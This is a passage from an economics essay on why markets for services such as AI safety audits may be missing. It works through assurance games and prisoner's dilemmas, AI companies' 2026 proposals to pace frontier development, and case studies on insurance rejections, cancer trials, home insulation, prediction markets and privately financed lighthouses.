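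The law can also be an obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He added that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so selling a service designed to carry out such an agreement could be risky. Sacks rejected this argument in his September reply. Constantin reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

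If lack of permission is the obstacle, the service should exist wherever permission isn't needed. We would expect auditors to examine open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can download, more often than closed ones. If the law is the obstacle, we would expect to find sellers in countries that allow the service, and new ones soon after a legal change. Anthropic's recent experience fits this pattern. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and by the end of November the company had begun working with them. METR already had the staff and skills, so access seems to have been the main thing missing. But if hardly anyone examines open-weight models in depth either, lack of permission cannot be the whole explanation.

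### Two developers and an auditor

An auditor offers an outside audit to two rival developers, A and B, and each can accept or decline. The numbers are each developer's gain, in arbitrary units.

| | B accepts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A declines** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If A expects B to accept, A does better by accepting (4) than by declining (3). If A expects B to decline, A does better by declining (3) than by accepting (1). The same is true for B. Both developers prefer the outcome where both accept (top left), but once both are declining (bottom right), neither will switch on its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

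Let q be the probability that B accepts. Accepting brings A an average of 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and declining brings 3 for certain, so A should accept only if q is greater than two thirds. Two developers who both want audits might therefore keep declining them for years because each thinks the other has only an even chance of accepting.

A credible announcement can solve this problem. Suppose B publicly says it will accept. B gains nothing by lying, because if it declines, it gets 3 whatever A does. A can therefore believe the announcement and accept too, and then neither has a reason to back out. This assumes that A knows B's payoffs. If A suspects that B would profit from leaving A to face an audit alone, the announcement will not be enough, and B may have to sign a contract with the auditor or let the examiners in first.

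In the second table, that suspicion is correct. A developer that declines while its rival accepts can release its models sooner and take the rival's customers, so it gets 5.

| | B accepts | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A declines** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A now does better by declining, because it gets 5 instead of 4 or 3 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both decline and get 3, though both would prefer 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An announcement achieves nothing here, because each developer would want its rival to believe the promise and would then gain by breaking it.

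A penalty for declining can help. A penalty of between one and two units turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a developer accepts only if it expects its rival to accept. Above two units, accepting is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of those who decline, the penalty has to be twice as large, because developers discount it by their chance of escaping it.

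Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose developers agree to audits, and each will refuse all later audits if a rival breaks the agreement. If breaking it gains a developer one unit immediately but loses it one unit in every later round, the agreement holds as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. It fails if a developer expects to win the race before its rival can respond, or if the rival cannot detect the cheating.

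An auditor could also offer a contract that takes effect only if both developers sign. Each would then choose between 4 and 3, so both should sign, and a court could hold them to it. A prisoner's dilemma among a few firms under one legal system is therefore a weaker explanation for a missing service than it first appears. Such a contract is much harder to arrange among ten developers in several countries. If it requires all ten signatures, any developer can block it, and if it requires nine, each developer hopes to be the one left out. Developers may also fear that signing together would break antitrust law.

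Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, treat responsible AI development as a problem of this kind. They argue that companies have the usual commercial and legal reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons seem weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm from an unsafe one falls on people other than the company and its customers. If companies would prefer to take more care than competition allows, as the three think many would, each is waiting for the others to take more care too.

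They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the tables:

- High trust is a high value of q.
- A large shared upside means a higher payoff than 4 when both accept.
- Low exposure means that a developer who accepts alone gets more than 1.
- Low advantage means that one who declines alone gets less than 5.
- A large shared downside means that both get less than 3 if neither accepts.

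Suppose a charity pays part of the cost of an audit, so that accepting alone brings 2 instead of 1. In the assurance game, A then needs to be only 50 percent sure that B will accept, down from 67 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same subsidy doesn't change A's choice, because refusing still brings A 5 rather than 4 if B accepts, and 3 rather than 2 if B refuses.

The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may be weak or absent in AI. They present their paper as a study of the more pessimistic cases. They also do not settle which of the two games the companies are playing, which matters a great deal for policy.

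### The campaign to slow down together

Some evidence comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

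John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, common knowledge could be almost enough to get companies to coordinate, because it raises each company's estimate of how likely the others are to join in. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. That is true in both games, so we can't infer from it which one the companies are in.

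Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in the autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law requiring companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit resident evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the most advanced development as a whole. According to details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

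Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period as an experiment, but it lasts only 14 days. Lifland, who works for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the shorter one would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by six weeks, which by the same estimate delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would take the smaller steps alone and ask for a law to cover the rest, but so would a company that mainly wanted good publicity.

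Amodei puts some faith in a voluntary mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the tables, this raises the payoff for acting alone. If that payoff rises above 3 in the assurance game, every developer will accept an audit without waiting for the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, one developer will accept, but its rival will still prefer 5 to 4, so a good example is not enough when the reward for ignoring it is large.

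The companies may be playing different games over different measures. Anthropic promised access to resident evaluators in September, and OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors in November, though no law required either to. This looks like an assurance game, in which one company's commitment makes the next one easier. Slowing down looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws or real enforcement by the start of December, while the models kept getting more powerful. Amodei concluded that only a law could "ensure universal compliance". But two months is a short test, and the accord may still hold.

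Even the evaluators may need more than a company's promise to be effective. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A resident evaluator who finds that a company has broken its promise can tell the public but cannot impose a fine.

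Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. He argued that it would impose fixed costs that large developers can afford and small ones cannot. The arithmetic supports this, since a $20 million testing requirement would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales and all the revenue of one with $20 million. Established companies have often welcomed rules that burden newcomers more than themselves.

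But a company trapped in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a law that binds its rivals. Microsoft, for example, called for rules on facial recognition in 2018 because, as Askell and colleagues explain, safeguards may not pay for themselves when nobody is liable for misuse. Since both explanations predict the request, the details of the proposal are better evidence. The proposed waiting period would fall on whoever has the most capable new model, so it would be an odd way to hold back start-ups. Amodei also wants to let individual states pass stricter laws and to keep developers liable even when they comply, and neither would protect Anthropic. Compulsory testing by licensed outsiders is closer to what Sacks fears. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from it, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download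 and alter.

### Compared with what?

Someone could accept all these mechanisms and still doubt that anybody should intervene. The economist Harold Demsetz gave the classic reason in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a reply to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private companies invest too little in research, because discoveries are hard to own and the risks are hard to insure, and that governments or other non-profit bodies should pay for more of it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal that no institution could reach, a method he called the "nirvana" approach. He argued that if writing an insurance policy costs more than the protection is worth, nothing is wasted when nobody sells it. A critic of the market has to show that some real alternative, with its own costs and mistakes, would do better.

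The test suite illustrates Demsetz's standard. The suite costs $5 million, and suppose a public agency would spend another $3 million on staff and procurement. If the agency were certain to succeed, $8 million would buy a suite worth $50 million. But its tests might be useless, or out of date by the time they are released. The spending is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a good suite is above 16 percent (8 divided by 50). Given the same free-rider problem, an agency that succeeds one time in three would be well worth having, and one that succeeds one time in ten would be worse than nothing.

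Demsetz's objection therefore leaves much of the case for intervention intact, but it changes what an advocate has to prove. It also applies to anyone who defends the absence of a service. They have to address how often this agency would make mistakes and how much damage those mistakes would do, not just point out that governments make them.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took this reasoning to its limit in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Calabresi observed that finding partners, bargaining with them and enforcing agreements have costs as real as the cost of steel. If people could make a Pareto improvement after paying those costs, they would already have made it, so whatever exists is efficient given what people know and what it costs them to organise. By this reasoning, the 1,000 companies have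 no test suite because bringing them together would cost more than the suite would be worth to them.

This seems to be the purest form of the argument from absent provision, but it can't defend any particular arrangement because it applies equally to whatever arrangement exists. If a legislature taxed the companies tomorrow and bought the suite, that outcome would exist and so would be efficient by the same reasoning. Calabresi concluded that looking for changes that hurt nobody is pointless as a guide to policy, not that people should leave the world as it is.

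Supporters of a proposal can still make two kinds of argument. One is that somebody has found a cheaper way to do things, such as a standard contract that lets rivals commit to audits together, or a method of checking a model without exposing its secrets. Calabresi's reasoning takes existing knowledge as given, so it cannot rule out new discoveries. The other is that a change is worth making although some people will lose by it. The developer in the earlier example would pay $10 billion for a safety programme worth $5 billion to its owners and $25 billion to society. A law requiring the programme would leave the owners $5 billion worse off, and the public has no practical way to compensate them. The law's supporters have to defend that loss openly, by arguing that the owners had no right to impose the risk or that $25 billion in safety is worth the price.

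## Can data tell a missing market from a bad product?

A legal ban, hidden risks or a lack of demand can each leave a market empty. To choose between these explanations, we need evidence that is much more likely under one than under the others. As an invented example, suppose we think a ban and a lack of demand are equally likely to be the reason nobody sells a service. If the ban is the reason, there is an 80 percent chance that sellers will appear within two years of its repeal. If a lack of demand is the reason, the chance is 10 percent. If sellers do appear in that time, the probability that the ban was the reason rises from 50 to 89 percent, and if none appear, it falls to 18 percent.

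Economists have looked for facts like this in insurance, cancer research and home insulation. An American court ruling on betting unintentionally produced another such fact.

### People insurers refuse at any price

American insurers refuse to cover some people at any price. Between 2007 and 2009, four of the largest health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual cover. Between 12 and 23 percent of 65-year-olds have a health condition that would disqualify them from insurance for long-term care, such as a nursing home stay.

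Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, asked why insurers reject these people instead of charging them more. The law mostly allows higher premiums, and these people are not certain to need care, so there is still a risk to insure. In his data, only 22.5 percent of the people whom long-term care insurers would refuse entered a nursing home within five years.

His explanation is adverse selection, in which the highest-risk people are the keenest to buy. An insurer can find out that an applicant has had a stroke, but it can't easily learn whether her children will look after her or how determined she is to keep living at home. If the insurer sets a price that suits the average stroke patient, those who expect to stay at home will decline. The remaining customers then cost more than average, so the insurer has to raise the price, which drives away more of the lower-risk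 customers, and this can continue until nobody is left.

Hendren worked out exactly when no policy can survive. Let p be a customer's probability of suffering the loss, which only she knows, and let m be the average probability among everyone whose risk is at least as high as hers. If a policy is attractive to her, it will attract all of them too. Let V be the value to her of one more dollar after the loss, divided by its value if there is no loss. V is greater than 1, because a dollar matters more to her when she is poorer. There can be no trade if, for every p below 1 found among the customers,

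V × p/(1 − p) ≤ m/(1 − m)

The left side is the most she would give up if there is no loss in return for an extra dollar if there is one. The right side is what an insurer must charge to break even on her and everyone riskier. If the right side is at least as large as the left for every customer, no insurer can attract anyone without losing money, even by offering policies with different prices and levels of cover.

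Suppose that risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The average risk among people at or above p is then (1 + p)/2, and the right side becomes (1 + p)/(1 − p). Dividing both sides by p/(1 − p) gives:

V ≤ 1 + 1/p

For a customer with a 50 percent risk, the right side is 3, so she would buy only if she were willing to pay three times the fair price for her own risk, a markup of 200 percent. At a risk of 80 percent the markup is 125 percent, and as the risk approaches certainty it falls towards 100 percent. A market can therefore exist only if customers will pay a markup of more than 100 percent, and few would. In a standard model, a fairly cautious person whose spending would fall by 10 percent after the loss would pay a markup of at most 37 percent.

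To test the theory, Hendren had to measure knowledge that insurers do not have. He used a survey in which older Americans estimated the percentage chance that they would move to a nursing home within five years and answered similar questions about disability and death. The survey then recorded what happened to them. Hendren also obtained insurers' normally unpublished guidelines on whom to refuse. If people's estimates predict what happens to them even after he accounts for everything insurers use to set prices, those people know something that insurers do not.

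The guesses predicted the outcome for all three kinds of insurance among people whom insurers would refuse, but he could not detect any predictive power among people whom insurers would accept. Long-term care insurers also refuse everybody over 80, however healthy, and healthy people's guesses begin to predict their future at around that age. The estimates for single years of age are imprecise, but a general lack of demand would give no reason to expect this pattern.

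Hendren then estimated the lowest markup at which an insurer could sell to each group and compared it with the markup customers might be willing to pay.

| Insurance | Markup needed for people insurers refuse | Markup needed for people insurers accept | Markup customers might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% | Up to about 60% for most 65-year-olds |
| Disability | 66% | 7% | 46% to 109% |
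| Life | 42% | 35% | About 37% |

The case is most convincing for long-term care, where the markup that insurers would need is well above what most people would pay. For disability insurance, the markup falls within the range of estimates of what people would pay, although Hendren thinks that range is too high. For life insurance, insurers would need similar markups for the two groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

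The economist Bryan Caplan is more sceptical of this kind of explanation. In *In Search of Another Theory of Missing Insurance Markets*, he calls adverse selection "more a convenient slogan than a convincing explanation". His example is flood insurance. Homeowners are unlikely to know more about floods than professional insurers, who can look up the height of a house and its distance from water. He suggests four other reasons why nobody sells the insurance:

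- Customers may suspect that any policy an insurer wants to sell them must be a bad deal.
- The insurance may not be worth its price, just as few drivers would insure against a scratch.
- People may underestimate the risk.
- They may expect the government to rescue them.

Caplan doubts the first, because it should not apply to an insurer with a good reputation. He also doubts the third, because floods get more news coverage than the car accidents that people do insure against. He favours a mixture of the other two, but admits he does not know.

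He also cites studies of life and car insurance which found that low-risk people often buy more cover than high-risk people. Hendren has a good answer to the life insurance evidence, which is that such studies examine only people who managed to buy a policy. Insurers had already turned away the applicants most likely to know something about their own risk that the insurer didn't, so adverse selection is hard to detect among the remaining customers.

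But that does not answer the point about floods. Adverse selection requires buyers to know something the seller cannot find out, and stroke patients fit that description much better than homeowners do. AI developers probably fit it better too, since they know things about their unreleased models that no insurer does.

Adverse selection also does not show that a government should step in. By Hendren's account, insurers who refuse these applicants are responding sensibly to what they can find out, and covering the applicants would require somebody to subsidise the policies or make healthier people buy them. He also leaves open why the applicants did not buy insurance before they fell ill. If they had not valued it, forcing them to buy it could leave them worse off. Group policies may be a gentler remedy. More than 30 percent of American private-sector workers have disability insurance through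 a group, usually their employer, while only 3 percent have an individual policy. People rarely choose a job because they expect to become disabled, so a group policy is less likely to attract mainly people who will claim.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Companies test many drugs for people dying of cancer and very few that might prevent it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) counted the trials listed in an American registry from 1973 to 2011.

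| Purpose of the trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has come back | Few | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

Early cancers may be scientifically harder to treat, or companies may expect too few customers. Budish and colleagues suspected that the payoff comes too late. Regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes longer to get when patients would live longer without it. A private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government funded an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

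An American patent lasts 20 years from the application, which a company usually files when it discovers the drug, long before making a sale. A company that started an 18-year trial on the day it applied would have only two years of protection left at the end, unless it obtained an extension. Managers may also be too impatient to wait for distant profits. The study could not show which of these matters more.

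Budish and colleagues used a difference in drug approval rules to separate the effect of slow payoff from that of difficult science. Regulators have long let makers of drugs for leukaemia and other blood cancers use blood counts as a substitute, or surrogate endpoint, for death rates, which respond to treatment much later. Regulators approved 92 percent of the blood-cancer drugs in the study on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53 percent of the drugs for other cancers.

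The number of trials falls as patients' survival improves, except for blood cancers. But companies run about as many trials on the deadliest blood cancers as on other equally deadly cancers. We should expect this if the length of trials is the cause, because surrogate endpoints save little time when patients survive only briefly. If blood cancers were easier to treat or more profitable in general, companies should run more trials on the deadliest ones too.

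This still does not prove that the market is failing, because anyone would rather have a cure sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones, since governments do not need to recover their costs before a patent expires. When five-year survival is 10 percentage points higher, there are 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. Both kinds of funder avoid slow projects, but companies avoid them more. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor were public.

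The registry names a sponsor for only about half the trials. Public funders may also have chosen slow projects because companies were neglecting them, so the gap may overstate how differently the two would behave on their own, though it would still be a sign of private neglect. The history of prevention drugs is consistent with such neglect. American regulators had approved six, and every approval relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

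The study also estimated the loss from the delays. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. If the others had kept pace, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with those cancers in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion. Market failure doesn't account for all of this loss, because faster trials would save lives even if companies already invested the right amount.

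A surrogate endpoint helps only if it predicts what patients care about. A drug can lower a protein that doctors use to track prostate cancer without helping anyone live longer, because the protein does not drive the disease. Finding a reliable surrogate can take decades. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government paid for, established that high blood pressure and high cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease, and later trials helped confirm blood pressure and cholesterol as surrogates. Companies then used them to win approval for several kinds of heart drug. A single company would have had little reason to pay for such a study, because its rivals could have used the results for free.

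Sellers of protection against rare AI disasters have a similar problem, since customers could wait decades to learn whether it works. A reliable early sign of danger could let customers find out sooner, as blood counts did for leukaemia drugs, but a misleading one would help sell services that don't work.

### Free insulation that few people wanted

Engineers have calculated for decades that better insulation and newer furnaces pay for themselves, yet many homeowners do not install them. Economists have blamed short-sightedness, poor information, a lack of credit, and conflicts of interest, such as when a landlord would pay for the work but the tenant would get the lower bills. They have given much less attention to the possibility that the improvements save less than engineers say.

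*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested this on an American programme that improves poorer families' homes for free. The programme pays only for work that an engineering model predicts will save at least as much as it costs. The average home received about $5,000 worth of improvements.

The experiment covered about 30,000 households in Michigan. The researchers chose a quarter of them at random and hired a company to encourage those households to apply. The company made nearly 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated, and helped people with the paperwork. Participation rose from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent, and the campaign cost more than $1,000 for each home improved.

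Choosing at random which homes to encourage let the researchers measure the true savings. The two groups were alike at the start, so any later difference in energy use should come from the extra 5 percent of homes that took part. If the encouraged group as a whole uses 1 percent less energy than the other group, the extra homes must have cut their use by about 20 percent, which is close to the study's estimate.

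The 20 percent cut was only about 30 percent as large as the model had projected. For the homes that joined because of the campaign, the work cost an average of $4,585. The model projected that their energy savings would be worth $9,810, while the researchers' central estimate was about $2,350.

Families might have chosen warmer rooms over lower bills, which would count as a benefit too. To check, surveyors measured the temperature inside several hundred homes. The improved homes were on average 0.65 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fowlie and colleagues calculated that a household paying for its own improvements would have earned an annual return of −2.3 percent. The return to society was −7.8 percent, even counting the benefit of less pollution.

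This supports the decision of homeowners who had declined to pay for such work. But the families in Michigan could have had it for free and saved an average of $233 a year, so its high cost cannot explain why so many refused it. Many were probably put off by the application, which asked for utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the home and a social security card for everyone living there. Some may not have believed that the work would ever get done. Their refusal did not reflect a judgment about the insulation, even though it turned out to be a poor investment.

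The results come from low-income homes in Michigan, a cold state, during a rush to spend government stimulus money. They leave out the comfort of a less draughty house, and because they are averages, some of the improvements may still have been worthwhile. But a study in another setting found that gas savings were 29 percent of the projection, so the Michigan results do not seem unusual.

One explanation for the inflated projections, reported in Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect* (2020), is that engineering firms face no penalty when the promised savings fail to appear, so they have little reason to correct their models. Regulators have put little pressure on them either. According to a survey that Fowlie and colleagues cite, regulators in 81 percent of the states with significant energy-saving programmes relied on advance estimates like these to judge how much the programmes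 had saved.

Most economists who studied this puzzle had assumed the projected savings were real and asked only why people ignored them. Supporters of an AI safety service can make the same mistake by explaining why companies will not buy it before anyone has measured what it does.

### Prediction markets after the law changed

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, traders as a group think the event has roughly a 60 percent chance. That estimate can be useful to people who never bet. According to the news site KEYT, 19 economists argued in the journal *Science* in 2008 that governments should lift unnecessary restrictions and allow contracts on any economically important event.

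Many supporters blamed the law for how small these markets remained. In May 2024 Whitaker and Mazlish disagreed, in Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren’t popular* (2024). They divided the people who trade in financial markets into three groups:

- Savers want their money to grow, but in a prediction market one person's gain is another's loss, and the platform takes a fee.
- Gamblers want excitement and a quick result, and most important questions about the future offer neither.
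- Sharps, meaning skilled traders, want to profit from less skilled ones. Without savers or gamblers they would have only one another to trade with, like poker champions at a table with no tourists.

Whitaker and Mazlish had good evidence that the law was not the main obstacle. American law already allowed contracts on most subjects other than elections, but on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, only ten contracts had attracted more than $100,000 in trading. In Britain even betting on elections was legal, yet the large betting exchange Betfair offered only a few dozen markets outside sport. Its customers had bet about £12 million on the American presidential race, about as much as they typically bet on one cricket match. Whitaker and Mazlish concluded that the number and size of these markets would not grow dramatically even if every legal barrier disappeared.

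They also argued from the absence of a provider. If many clients wanted protection against political or scientific events, they reasoned, banks would already be selling it. This is a fair use of the argument, because there are many banks and each could charge its own clients. Their argument was weaker when they suggested that companies would have taken up forecasting sooner if they lacked good information about the future. As they themselves pointed out, people who have not paid can also learn market prices, so forecasting could have a large public benefit even if no company would pay for it.

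The newsletter post *Disagreements with Work In Progress Article “Why prediction markets aren’t popular”* objects that weather derivatives, which pay out according to temperature, rainfall and the like, share the supposed defects of prediction markets and still trade successfully. Whitaker and Mazlish had partly anticipated this by accepting that a market can thrive without savers or gamblers if its customers want to reduce a risk, as users of weather derivatives often do. But their argument then depends on their claim that few people want protection against other events.

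In September 2024, four months after the article appeared, a federal court ruled that the regulator could not block large commercial markets in political predictions. Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026), which is strongly critical of the industry, reports that the most an American could legally bet in such markets rose from $850 to $7 million.

Trading then grew far beyond what Whitaker and Mazlish had expected. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* reports that people now bet billions of dollars a month, whereas Whitaker and Mazlish had estimated that people bet about $1 billion on the whole 2020 presidential election. In November 2024, people bet $400 million on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on a disputed election in Romania. KEYT reports that there are now contracts on just about anything.

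The ruling does not explain all of the growth in betting. It came just before a presidential election, when betting would have risen anyway. Polymarket, one of the two largest firms, was still closed to Americans when Whitaker and Mazlish wrote, so some of its early growth must have come from elsewhere. But the election cannot explain why people are still betting billions a month long after it ended.

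Whitaker and Mazlish were therefore wrong about the size of the market, but they may have been right about why people bet. They had expected gamblers to come for exciting events with devoted followers, and elections fit that description. *Prediction Market Philosophers Got What They Wanted. They're Not Happy About It* reports that Kalshi denies resembling a bookmaker, on the grounds that its customers bet against one another and not against the company. That difference is real, but it doesn't show whether customers come for the information or the thrill.

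In 2008 the hope was that the markets would produce useful forecasts, and their results on that are less impressive. KEYT credits them with some successes, such as favouring Trump in 2024 when leading polls and commentators did not, and anticipating the inflation rate. But Asterisk lists five ways prices could inform the public and finds that the supply of bets seems to match what readers want to know in only one of them, monitoring risks.

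Both sides seem to have been partly right, because "prediction markets" covers two products. The law was holding back betting on popular events, while forecasts of obscure but important events still lack paying customers. Someone who looked only at the total amount bet would conclude that the economists of 2008 had been entirely right.

### Which test to run first

Each of these kinds of evidence answers a different question, and each can mislead in its own way.

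| Evidence | What it helps to separate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asking customers what they expect, then checking what happens | Hidden information and low demand | Too few of the events may happen to check the guesses |
| A change or difference in the rules | A legal or practical obstacle and low demand | Something else may change at the same time |
| Comparing public funders with companies | Low profit and a poor idea | Public funders may imitate companies or make their own mistakes |
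| A field trial | A product that works and one that only looks good in a model | The result may not apply elsewhere |

Only the field trial directly measures whether a product works. The others mainly help explain why nobody sells it, which can at best show that the lack of a seller isn't evidence against the idea. So a supporter with a limited budget should usually start with a trial, if a reasonably cheap one is possible.

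For AI safety services, whether data can tell a missing market from a bad product depends on who the customers are. A randomised trial needs a large group, and only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. But thousands of companies use AI agents. A charity could offer free safety tests to a random quarter of them and compare the two groups' accident rates over the following year. It would learn about ordinary accidents but very little about catastrophes, which are too rare to count. It should also keep the application form short, because some companies may turn down useful tests to avoid the paperwork.

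## What do lighthouses, boiler inspection and internet security software show?

When a service has too few customers for a trial, the history of older services can help. Economists' favourite example is the lighthouse, which for more than a century they treated as something no company could sell. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for personal gain unless the state rewarded them from a compulsory levy, because nobody can make a passing ship pay a toll. Paul Samuelson repeated the point in his textbook without Mill's exception. He added that guiding one more ship costs nothing, so a toll that keeps any ship away is wasteful even if it can be collected.

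Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, complained that no economist he knew of had thoroughly studied how lighthouses were paid for. He found that private individuals had built most of the early ones in England. Trinity House, a seamen's guild with powers from the Crown, had the right to build them but was reluctant to spend its own money. In 1614 about 300 shipmasters, owners and fishermen asked Trinity House for lighthouses at Winterton in Norfolk, and it seems to have done nothing. It built none from 1610 to 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. Private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses that England and Wales had in 1820.

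A builder first gathered signatures from shipowners who said they would benefit from a lighthouse and were willing to pay. The king could then grant a patent giving the builder the right to put up the lighthouse and charge ships for it. Agents at the ports, often customs officers, collected the fees when ships docked. They worked out which lights each ship had passed and charged a fraction of a penny per ton for each light.

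Some private lighthouse builders lost heavily, while others left their successors a fortune. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on the first lighthouses on the Eddystone rocks, took in £4,000, and died there when a storm destroyed the tower in 1703. Parliament made the remaining private owners sell to Trinity House in 1836, and the Skerries lighthouse alone cost £445,000.

### Were these lighthouses private?

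Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, objected that the government did much more for these owners than it does for an ordinary business. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, also challenged Coase's conclusion. She noted that the Crown set the charges, imposed them on shipowners and helped to collect them, if necessary with fines or prison. Lighthouse finance can take at least five forms:

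1. Private owners get no help from the state, even with enforcing contracts.
2. The state enforces contracts and property rights, as it does for any business.
3. The state also sets the toll, keeps competitors away and makes ships pay.
4. The state runs the lighthouse and charges ships.
5. The state runs the lighthouse and taxpayers pay.

Coase's examples belong in the third group. Hansen (2015), in *Coase on Lighthouses and Economics*, defends him by pointing out that Coase himself described the royal grants and the customs officers, so his critics dispute his labels more than his facts. This defence is mostly fair, but Coase also wrote that the government's role was limited to establishing and enforcing property rights, which understates a power to fix prices and imprison people who did not pay.

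The number of private lighthouses in 1820 therefore depends on the definition. There were dozens by Coase's definition, and there may have been none by a stricter one. Whether a private provider is absent also depends on the definition. Before the king granted a patent, 300 people had asked for the service at Winterton, but an observer there would have found no seller because nobody had the right to charge for it.

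William Barnett and Walter Block have looked for lighthouses that did not need the right to compel payment. Barnett and Block (2007), in *Coase and Van Zandt on Lighthouses*, accept that Coase was wrong but insist that private lighthouses existed. Block and Barnett (2008), in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses*, explain that these belonged to charities, which they count as private because nobody was forced to contribute. They found no lighthouse that made a profit without compulsory payments. Charity could be an unreliable source of income. One hermit who tried to run a lighthouse on donations soon had the mayor of Hull ask the king for the right to charge every ship entering the harbour.

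Block and Barnett still think a profitable lighthouse was possible. They suggest its owner could have shamed companies that refused to pay, or turned off the light when only their ships were nearby. Coase had already mocked a similar idea, picturing a keeper who switches off the lamp just as it becomes useful and argues with the captain about the price.

The suggestion that insurers could have paid for lighthouses is better, since insurers lose money when ships sink. But each insurer could free ride on the others, so the plan works only if most of them join. American fire insurers later came to pay for product testing in this way.

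### A lightship paid for in coffee-houses

The best candidate for a profitable light without compulsory payment is the lightship at the Nore, a sandbank in the mouth of the Thames. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) describes how David Avery, an inventor with little money, and Robert Hamblin, a barber who had become a ship's master, moored a vessel with two lanterns there in 1731. Before then, ships arriving at night had often anchored until morning to avoid running aground.

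Their patent covered only the invention and gave them no power to make anyone pay. They left parchment sheets in coffee-houses and taverns, where shipowners could sign a promise to pay for each voyage, and they also collected money at the port. A 200-ton ship paid 12 pence. Other lighthouses typically charged at least a quarter of a penny per ton, or 50 pence for the same ship.

Candela and Geloso estimate that the lightship cost between £298 and £345 a year to run and could have brought in £675 if everybody had paid. It would therefore have made a profit with only a little over half of that revenue. These figures don't measure what the two men actually earned.

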